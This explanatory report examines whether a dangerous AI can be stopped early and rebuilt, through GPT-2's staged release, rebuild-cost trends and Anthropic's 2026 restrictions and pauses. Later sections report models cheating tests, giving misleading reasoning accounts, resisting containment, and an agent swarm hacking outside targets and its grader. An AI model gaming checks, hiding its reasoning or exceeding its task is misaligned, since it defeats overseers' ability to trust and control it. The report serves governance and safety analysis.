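# Can a dangerous AI be stopped early, and could it be rebuilt from what is left?

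## What would have to be stopped, and what could be kept

Some researchers and governments fear that an AI system could one day help people make weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. One response is to stop such a system early, before its makers finish it or before many people use it. A company can withhold its own model. A government can stop everyone in its territory by law, or an enemy by force. The stop may not last, because an AI system consists largely of files and know-how, and both can remain after the project ends.

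The fear has some expert support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, judged that AI systems at the time could not yet escape human control, though they were getting better at relevant skills such as working unsupervised. It also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Much of the worry is about a more distant prospect, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

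### From idea to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. It begins as ideas about how to build and train it. Nearly all frontier models use deep learning, in which engineers set up a network of simple connected units instead of writing rules for the software to follow. A training program then adjusts the strength of each connection, a number called a weight, until the network does well on examples. Researchers try new designs on small networks first, where a failed design wastes little computing power. They then write the code for a large network while other teams collect and clean the data.

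The next ingredient is compute, which means both the amount of calculation and the chips that do it. Engineers count calculation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They often measure the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023.

Pretraining comes first and usually uses the most compute. The model receives some text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After enough text, the weights hold a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning ability. Further training on sample answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions then turns this text predictor into something useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,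 gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when the model is used. An authority that watched only for very large pretraining runs would therefore miss part of the progress.

The company then tests the model for dangerous abilities as well as ordinary faults before releasing it. Most companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download.

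Everything before wide use can count as the system's infancy. The term is slightly misleading for the last part of this period, when a finished model may already be in use inside the company and perhaps at a few partner firms. The model has its full abilities by then, and anyone who stole it would have the complete system.

### Four ways to stop it, and secrecy

A developer's last chance to step in is just before release. Withholding the model keeps it from the public, but it still exists. Staff can go on using it, and keeping it from everyone else depends on the security of the servers.

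Postponing the training stops the work earlier, before there are new weights to steal. But the chips, code and staff remain, and the staff will probably have better ideas by the time they start. If a leading developer waits twelve months and its closest competitor is four months behind, the competitor arrives first and the world gets the new capability only four months late. The delay to the world is the shorter of the wait and the lead, assuming that the competitor neither speeds up nor joins the wait.

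An attacker could destroy or sabotage the project without the consent of the people running it, by bombing the data centre, cutting off its power, or breaking into its network and corrupting the files. Buildings and chips take time to replace, but the files could be restored from a single backup in another city. An attack on the building at night would probably also leave the researchers alive, with the knowledge needed to rebuild the system.

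A ban on research would act at the earliest stage, when people are still developing the ideas. If one or more governments enforce it on everyone who might build more capable AI, the result is a halt rather than a delay by one developer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a narrow halt in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book against building superintelligence. People would keep their chatbots and self-driving cars, and medical AI could continue under supervision. Governments would make sure nobody used AI chips to develop more capable systems, and the better they could check this, the more other work they could allow. Yudkowsky and Soares would also like emergency off-switches in the chips, but they concede that these alone would not solve the problem, since there may be no warning before it is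 too late to use them. A draft treaty would write a ban of this general kind into international law.

The ban is kept narrow to make it bearable, and that would probably work. But a world that goes on using today's models also keeps their weights, most of the chips and a workforce that knows how the models run. Stopping anyone from using these to build a dangerous AI would then depend almost entirely on the ban and the checks behind it.

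Secrecy can support any of these measures, but it is not a stop in itself. Withholding a model but publishing the method mainly hinders people who lack the chips to train their own. Keeping the method secret as well is hard. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that so many teams contribute to a large model that many people end up with access to the weights. The paper recommends protecting the data, the design and every stage of training, though it expects attackers to target the finished model's weights first. Secrecy also makes a stop harder to verify, because a laboratory that shows outsiders nothing cannot easily prove that it has ceased work.

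### Three things that can survive

The most complete remnant is the set of model weights. They are ordinary files, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without training it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes weights as the end product of the developer's entire investment, so a thief gets the model's abilities without doing the research, and a rival country might make up years of disadvantage. Safeguards are often part of the weights themselves, and researchers have shown that training on a fairly small number of additional examples can remove the safeguards while leaving the abilities intact. A developer also cannot recall weights that it has published. However, the holder gets the model only as it stood on the day of copying, and improving it much takes further training and more of the original developer's skills.

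A training recipe is the code, data and settings that let someone train the model again. They would still need chips and a new training run, which rules out almost everyone for a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, including compute, data and specialised labour. Having the recipe saves much of the data work and labour, but very little of the compute.

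If both the weights and the recipe are gone, knowledge remains in people's heads and in published papers. Rebuilding from that knowledge takes chips, skilled people and time, because the team has to rewrite the code, reassemble the data, train the model again and repeat some of the original mistakes. Papers are a poor substitute for the people, because part of what experts know is tacit knowledge, skill that nobody has fully written down. This is one reason it matters whether a disbanded team scatters or moves together to a new employer.

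None of these obstacles stays the same height. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, lowers the price of rebuilding every year that research goes on anywhere. If a training run needs compute *C* today, and better methods halve the requirement every *h* months, then after *t* months it needs

$$C \times 2^{-t/h}.$$

If a training run costs $400 million and research halves the computing power it needs every year, the same capability will cost $50 million three years later, even if chip prices don't fall. A stop that lets general AI research continue therefore becomes less effective over time. This is the best practical argument for banning research as well as withholding releases, and it applies even if nobody kept the original plans.

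Somebody very likely did keep the files. A laboratory that means to evade a ban will hide a copy, but a law-abiding one may also want to keep its files because it thinks the work should resume once it is safe. That view is common among people who worry about AI. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the governance researcher Matthijs Maas distinguishes delay from restraint, by which he means giving up a technology indefinitely. He observes that thinkers concerned with the very long-term future have mostly wanted advanced AI to be built eventually, because it could help against disease, poverty and other catastrophes. Permanent restraint appeals mainly to those who think safe AI is almost impossible. For everyone else, keeping an archive is a sensible precaution, but the archive would be just as useful to a thief or to a later government less willing to wait.

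### An old question

In an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler suggested that machines were evolving and might displace mankind. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagines a country that took the idea seriously. Centuries before the narrator arrives, a scholar there persuaded his countrymen that machines would supplant them. After a civil war that reportedly halved the population, the winning side destroyed every machine that had not been in use for at least 271 years, burned the engineering books and workshops, and outlawed further invention.

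The ban holds for centuries, but the destruction is incomplete. Once the anger has faded, antiquaries hunt out the surviving fragments, put them in museums and write treatises on what each machine was for, with no thought of using them. By the time the narrator has his watch confiscated and sees the broken steam engines in their glass cases, the Erewhonians have recovered much of the knowledge their ancestors burned, and only law and custom keep them from building machines. In the sequel, *Erewhon Revisited* (1901), the king repeals the law, partly because the queen wants a watch and partly because he expects more revenue. The narrator returns after twenty years to find an ironworks.

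Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the question into modern debate with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that "ideas can't be put back in a box" and that, unlike uranium, they don't need to be mined or refined. His hopeful example was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which rested on the realisation that such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to copy. The same is broadly true of model weights. The example is a weaker guide to banning research, because countries that gave up germ warfare went on making vaccines, and nobody has found an equally usable line between safe and dangerous AI research. Joy expected verification to be difficult wherever forbidden work looks like legitimate work.

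Training a frontier AI model takes a vast data centre, and most schemes for a halt depend on that fact. This runs against his prediction that the new technologies would need no large facilities, so that knowledge alone would be enough for a small group to do terrible harm.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but rejected Joy's remedy, arguing that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible practitioners. He was willing to accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can reproduce in the wild. He also liked a design in which each tiny replicating machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that having the machine would not be enough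 to copy it. A model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers works on a similar principle. Kurzweil's objection about driving work underground is strongest where copies already exist, because a hidden group could run stolen weights far more easily than it could hide the construction of a frontier data centre.

Fifteen years later OpenAI's founders announced that they would share what they developed with everyone, and the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a careful Dr. Good, who has worked out how to build a superintelligence but holds off while she tests it, and a Dr. Amoral, who only wants to be first. If she has put her findings online, he can download the plans, load them into his supercomputer and switch it on. Publication thus lets "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research." Alexander acknowledged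 that his argument assumes AI goes from feeble to superhuman very quickly and is hard to control once it does. If progress is slow and control is easy, he thought, sharing has the merit of preventing a monopoly. The argument also assumes that Dr. Amoral owns a supercomputer, so publishing the plans is less dangerous when fewer people have one.

The historical record gives some hope that a technology can be stopped. Maas's list on Verfassungsblog includes 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they dropped, and a ban on firearms in Japan that lasted 250 years. Inventors in England did not develop mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. People tend to forget weapons that nobody built, so the true number of such cases may be higher. Maas expects AI to be harder to stop. Past projects were easier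 to abandon when they would make no profit until the end or when a single institution controlled them, whereas AI has many developers, who sell their intermediate products.

We can compare stops by asking four questions. The first is what was stopped: a release, a training run, a building, or a whole line of research. The second is which of the weights, recipe and knowledge survived. The third is how much later the capability arrived than it would have without the stop. This delay is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The fourth is who could rebuild, given the chips, money and skilled people that the surviving pieces still required.

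## GPT-2: a model held back in 2019 and rebuilt by outsiders

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and, in the same post, declined to release it. The model had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. It was weak by the standards of a few years later. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half its samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. But it could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of fluent text, and OpenAI considered the quality unprecedented.

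OpenAI published a technical paper, a smaller version of the model with 8 per cent as many weights, and code for generating text from that version. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Much of the knowledge was therefore public, including how OpenAI had chosen the web pages in its dataset, by following links that had earned at least three points on the discussion site Reddit.

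OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, automate abuse on social media, and produce spam and phishing. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it, but said that withholding it would reduce the number of organisations able to do so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the implications of such systems. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure it was right, and promised to return to the subject in six months.

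### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI replaced its refusal to publish the full model with a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, studying the effects of each before publishing the next. The May version had about a quarter as many weights as the full model, and OpenAI gave selected partners access to the bigger versions. It published the May version partly because it judged that many others could already train a model of that size.

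The August version was half the size of the full model. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion weights. None of these groups had published a model of GPT-2's full size. Some of them had decided against releasing a large version, including the software company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy had announced a replica and said he would publish it. Leahy admitted in his *Addendum* on the model that it was not identical to OpenAI's, because he lacked some details of the method, and that he had made beginner's mistakes in testing it.

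OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019), together with its code. Larger models from other developers were already public, but OpenAI had kept to its timetable to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which was too low to rely on by itself. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

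That last finding is weaker than it sounds, since for most of the nine months the public had only the smaller versions to misuse. But the smaller versions were nearly as persuasive. When Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, the full model scored 6.91 and the half-size model 6.72. Anyone who wanted to flood the internet with plausible rubbish could have started in August with the half-size model, with little loss of credibility.

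### Two students and somebody else's code

Later that August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students in computer science at Brown University, put a replica of the full model online. Neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues presented the replication as a test of OpenAI's strategy, which they thought depended on such models being hard to replicate without specialised knowledge.

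The students had a lot to work from. The published paper described the design and the training objective. They adapted Grover's code and could reuse most of its settings, because Grover had been trained on a similarly large body of text. OpenAI's releases of the smaller models included the tool that splits text into the pieces the model reads.

The dataset took more work. Gokaslan and Cohen started from a public archive of Reddit posts, extracted the links with more than three upvotes, and downloaded the pages with a modified version of an open-source program. They then removed Wikipedia pages, text in other languages, near-duplicates and very short documents. OpenAI had explained little about its own cleaning, so much of this was guesswork. They asked the GPT-2 team for clarification several times but didn't get it.

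Google donated the computing time, which Gokaslan and colleagues valued at about $50,000. They reported that their replica had similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most test datasets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the replica was about as good as GPT-2 at the task both were trained for. Its weights and training data were different, but that would hardly matter for most purposes, including most harmful ones.

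They gave two reasons for publishing. The first was that replication was easy enough for many others to do it, so withholding one more copy would achieve little. The second was that defenders needed large language models, which were the best available tools for detecting text that such models had written. Any of the five or more other groups could have made the first argument, and a policy of restraint fails as soon as one of them publishes for that reason. The second argument is harder to assess. OpenAI did find that detectors worked better when it trained them on the output of larger models, but in May it had published around 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2, including the full one, so outsiders could train a detector without having the weights.

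By not releasing everything in February, OpenAI delayed access to the full model by about six months for people who could not train such a model themselves. The delay was shorter, and perhaps close to zero, for a company like Nvidia. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes a new wave of interest in the students' dataset after chatbots arrived, so the public now has a permanent substitute for one part of the recipe that OpenAI withheld.

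### The falling price of a rebuild

OpenAI never published the cost of training GPT-2. The usual estimate is $43,000, which Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, calculates as the price of running 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. The hardware details come from a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has repeatedly retrained GPT-2 for less.

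His first notable attempt used llm.c, a stripped-down training program. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) reports that in July 2024 llm.c could train a model of GPT-2's full size in 24 hours on one machine with eight H100 chips, for $672. His next project, *nanochat*, turned the exercise into a public race to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks, in the shortest time on the same kind of machine. The latest record listed by RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, is 1.65 hours, from 14 March 2026. That run would cost about $40 at nanochat's assumed rental price of $24 an hour.

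| Date | Training run | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Brown University replica | not stated | $50,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | nanochat | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The earlier halving formula for compute works for dollars too. If the original run cost *C* and the cost falls by a factor *r* every year, then a rebuild *t* years later costs

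$$\text{cost}(t) = \frac{C}{r^{t}}.$$

From February 2019 to March 2026 is about 7.1 years, so

$$r = \left(\frac{43{,}000}{40}\right)^{1/7.1} \approx 2.67.$$

The cost of matching GPT-2 has therefore halved roughly every eight and a half months. Now take a model whose final training run costs $100 million. Its price has to fall by a factor of 100 to reach $1 million, and the time this takes is

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 2.67} \approx 4.7 \text{ years}.$$

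On these assumptions, a run that cost $100 million at the end of 2026 would cost $1 million in the second half of 2031. Only large companies and governments can repeat a $100 million run, but many universities and medium-sized firms, and some criminal groups, could repeat it for $1 million.

Unlike the smooth curve, the actual cost fell faster after the llm.c run than before it. Between 2019 and llm.c, it fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and at that rate the cost of the $100 million model would take six years to reach $1 million. Between llm.c and the latest nanochat record, it fell by a factor of about 5.4 a year, which would take less than three. Both of the later runs used eight H100s, and the rental price hardly changed, so nearly all of the recent drop came from software, methods and data. Switching to a better dataset cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, one of the largest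 single improvements. AI systems also contributed. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, cites the speed-ups that an automated research program found for nanochat as an example of autonomous AI research.

The formula also doesn't fit the first few months. It implies a price of about $26,000 by August 2019, but the Brown students' run was worth nearly twice that. Someone who rebuilds a model immediately has the same chips as the original developer and knows less about the method, so the savings come later, once many people have worked on the problem.

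Nanochat also may not count as a rebuilt GPT-2. It beats GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, but it has a different design, was trained on different text, and may well be worse at something the tests leave out. This is only a modest comfort for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, since someone who wants to rebuild a capability doesn't need the same model.

### Would the rate hold for a frontier model?

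Broader estimates are similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The match with GPT-2's eight and a half months is partly luck, because the 8.4-month figure covers only better methods, whereas the dollar cost of GPT-2 also reflects cheaper chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain from methods at about 3 times a year and the gain from hardware at 1.3 times. Together, these would cut the cost of the $100 million model to $1 million in 3.4 years. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates as high as 60 times a year for methods. At that rate, the same fall would take little more than one year.

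All of these figures assume that progress has the same rate for models of any size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption and found it doubtful. They tried to account, piece by piece, for a claimed 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency from better methods between 2012 and 2023. They replaced a small model's modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

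Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the design that GPT-2 and nearly all later language models use, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extended to the amounts of compute used in 2023, the trend implies that switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text gave a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with very little compute, the gain over the whole period may have been only about 20 times,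 less than the improvement in chips.

The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had 29 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2. They note that the results are sensitive to the measured slope for LSTMs. They also ran no experiments on training data, which has been important for nanochat. But the main finding fits practical experience. Karpathy tried many of his ideas on models that train in five minutes, and one of his lessons was that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer".

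Costs at the frontier will not necessarily fall faster than they did for GPT-2, even though the largest gains go to the largest budgets. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the biggest gain in the study came before 2019 and is not part of the 2.67. Another gain of that size may come, but no one can predict when from the GPT-2 curve.

The estimate also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that all use the same improved design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Starting from GPT-2 similarly makes progress look faster, because it had so much left to improve. A frontier model of 2026 already contains many of the improvements that made GPT-2 cheap to rebuild, so someone rebuilding it cannot gain from them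 again. The 4.7 years are therefore best taken as an illustration of the arithmetic. The true figure for a well-optimised model could be considerably longer, though it could be shorter if AI systems take over much of the research.

A stop could also change the rate of progress. If the most valuable methods help only in large training runs, a ban on those runs would make the methods harder to discover and to use. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small models at two sizes and found that some improvements helped at both, with a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. They conclude that restricting chips would slow progress without preventing all of it. Work like nanochat would continue, because each attempt costs less than a restaurant meal for two and anyone who rents the machine can join in.

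### Was it worth doing?

The argument started the day after the announcement, when *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model, without claiming to settle the matter. By August critics could point to the replicas. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers had dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt. Cohen told the magazine that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the idea of a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The fanfare may have been counterproductive, because refusing to publish a model encourages others to prove that the refusal makes no difference, and two students with no background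 in the field set out to do so.

Those who defended holding the model back also had a point. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that research could not go on sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse what they released. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described the delay as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Some of that happened. Outside researchers studied the model before its release, and several other developers adopted the same caution, results that a publicity stunt would not normally produce. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, took a middle view that has held up well: staged release did little for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but it could serve as a precedent.

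Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave MIT Technology Review much the same justification. He said that a field hoping to build far more powerful systems would need examples of how to handle risky research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. But in June 2024, looking back at GPT-2 in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because their timing and severity are so hard to foresee. He still supported the original post's call for governments to monitor AI more systematically.

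Withholding GPT-2 prevented access for only about six months. It was never going to work for long, because the training run took about $50,000 of computing, a paper explained the method, and another laboratory had published usable code. None of this need be true of a frontier model, which costs thousands of times more to train and whose developer may publish very little about it. The precedent of staged release has lasted longer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that some researchers still recommended it, and in 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a much more capable model. But staged release does little if the developer loses control of the files, and the same study gives an example. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers, meaning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

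## Anthropic in 2026: a restricted release and a postponed training run

Seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic also withheld a language model, and this time the danger was easier to see. By March 2026 the company had found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could break into computer systems about as well as a national government's hackers. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that Anthropic "stumbled upon" this ability, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. In April it announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in important software and repair them before attackers had a comparable tool.

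In 2019, OpenAI hoped that a delay would give people time to discuss the risks. Glasswing gave them a more definite task, repairing flaws, and a repaired flaw stays repaired after other developers catch up. Even a short delay can therefore be worthwhile, provided people repair flaws faster than competitors catch up. That is difficult because, once a flaw is found, somebody has to write the fix and a great many users may have to install it.

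### How long could the restriction last?

Mythos was far harder to rebuild than GPT-2. Two students with donated computing time could not have done it, so the likely rebuilders were the few companies that already had the chips and the staff. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By these estimates, counting from April 2026, an American competitor would have had a similar model by about the end of the summer, and a Chinese developer would have one between October 2026 and April 2027. The estimates are rough, come from the head of one of the competing companies, and concern models in general rather than skill at hacking.

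Events that summer fit the estimate for American companies. In July, AI agents at OpenAI running on unreleased models broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face. The break-in shows that a competitor had serious hacking ability about three months after Glasswing began, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI had matched Mythos.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published on 2 December, less than eight months after the Glasswing announcement, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) treats a model called Fable as the public counterpart of Mythos. But a public model of this kind comes with safeguards against helping people carry out cyberattacks. As long as the safeguards hold, Anthropic can sell most of the model's abilities while withholding the one that worried it.

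Restricting Mythos does not prevent people from downloading an open-weight model with the same skills and removing its safeguards. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If Amodei's figures are right, defenders had at most a year before such a model could be available.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some employees think restricted access should become permanent. In *Scoop*, a report for Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which were far ahead of anything on sale and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

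The sources described two technical difficulties. First, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Second, safety staff used to catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models write out less of it and sometimes give a harmless-looking account that doesn't match what they are doing. Employees who speak anonymously may be more worried than their colleagues, so how many of them spoke is weak evidence of what most employees think. Still, neither company denied the substance of their claims. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

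It may even make things worse, because the most valuable internal use of a model is research on the next one. Patel argues that this is the most dangerous use for a system that nobody fully trusts. He reasons that if monitoring software can't catch the model helping a customer with a bioweapon, it probably can't catch the model corrupting its successor's training data either. He would bar developers from using any model to build the next one until the public had been using it for at least 90 days.

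The argument works well for accidents and loss of control. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a company's engineers are a much smaller and better-known group than its customers and are unlikely to try to make a bioweapon. A model could therefore be safe enough for the engineers to use but not for the customers. But Patel also gives a reason to expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, whether or not that is safer. Preparing a model for sale takes safeguards, legal work and extra training in skills like slide design, which distract a company from improving its models. The faster models are improving, the more progress a company loses with each month of distraction.

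### The run that waited until January

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and has also put off the full internal use of one frontier model. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that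 safety and security could keep pace with development.

Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

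Amodei said that smaller-scale research continued during the postponement and would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment, security and monitoring. These employees set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaned training data, and replaced outside software with their own. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

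That security work may matter more than the six-week delay. Stolen weights are valuable, so it makes sense to secure the servers before putting a better model on them, and the added security remains after training resumes.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by postponing the run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway, in which case it would have given up almost nothing. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would tempt somebody to blow the whistle. Amodei's answer to such doubts is to give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, which Anthropic has begun doing with METR.

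### A waiting period for new models

In the same essay, Amodei proposed requiring every AI company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which applies to each new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

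A rule like this needs a waiting period that outsiders can check. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests starting it when the developer gives an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. If anyone changes the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches. Until the period ends, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The rule would apply to any version substantially more capable than the last one to complete its waiting period, so a company could not avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into many small ones.

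Under this design, the developer may keep training while it waits. If training had to stop, each version submitted for testing would delay the next, so the developer would submit as few as possible. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the pause, and could apply them all at once when training resumed.

### Why six weeks can buy three days

The length of a pause says little about how much later a dangerous capability will arrive. Suppose that a company pauses one part of its work for *P* days, while the rest goes on and delivers a fraction *f* of the progress the company would normally have made. The capability is then late by

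$$P(1-f).$$

If everything stops, *f* is zero and the delay is as long as the pause. If the company can mostly work around what it paused, *f* is close to one and the delay is short.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027*, has a computer model of takeoff, the period in which AI does a growing share of the research that improves it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in this model Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. For a 42-day pause, that would imply an *f* of 93 to 95 per cent.

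This estimate is high, but the work that continued during the delay makes it plausible. Engineers could still use existing models to write code and run experiments, and could improve those models with further training, which has lately been a major source of progress. Any better method they found in December could go into the January run, making the new model better than the November version would have been. So the next Claude might arrive a month late while Anthropic's research as a whole is only a few days behind. That would reconcile the forecast with Amodei's remark that continuing research would not make up most of the delay, since he was talking about the model and the forecasters were talking about what comes after it. Lifland also thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate.

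A waiting period slows research in another way. During a wait of *w* days, engineers have to keep using the old model, with which they work at speed *s*<sub>old</sub>, instead of the new one, with which they would work at speed *s*<sub>new</sub>. They still get something done, so each wait costs them less than *w* days. But the rule applies again to the next model, and the one after that. Over *n* models the total delay is roughly

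$$n \times w \times \left(1-\frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

Olle Häggström, a critic of Amodei's plan, made the simplest version of this calculation. He supposed that AI would pass beyond human control after six more generations and that research would stop completely during each 14-day wait, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He called both assumptions optimistic, and the second is certainly too generous, because researchers would keep working during the waits. If each new model made research 50 per cent faster, waiting to use it would delay research by only a third of each wait, or 28 days in total. With six 60-day waits, the same speed-up would give a total delay of 120 days.

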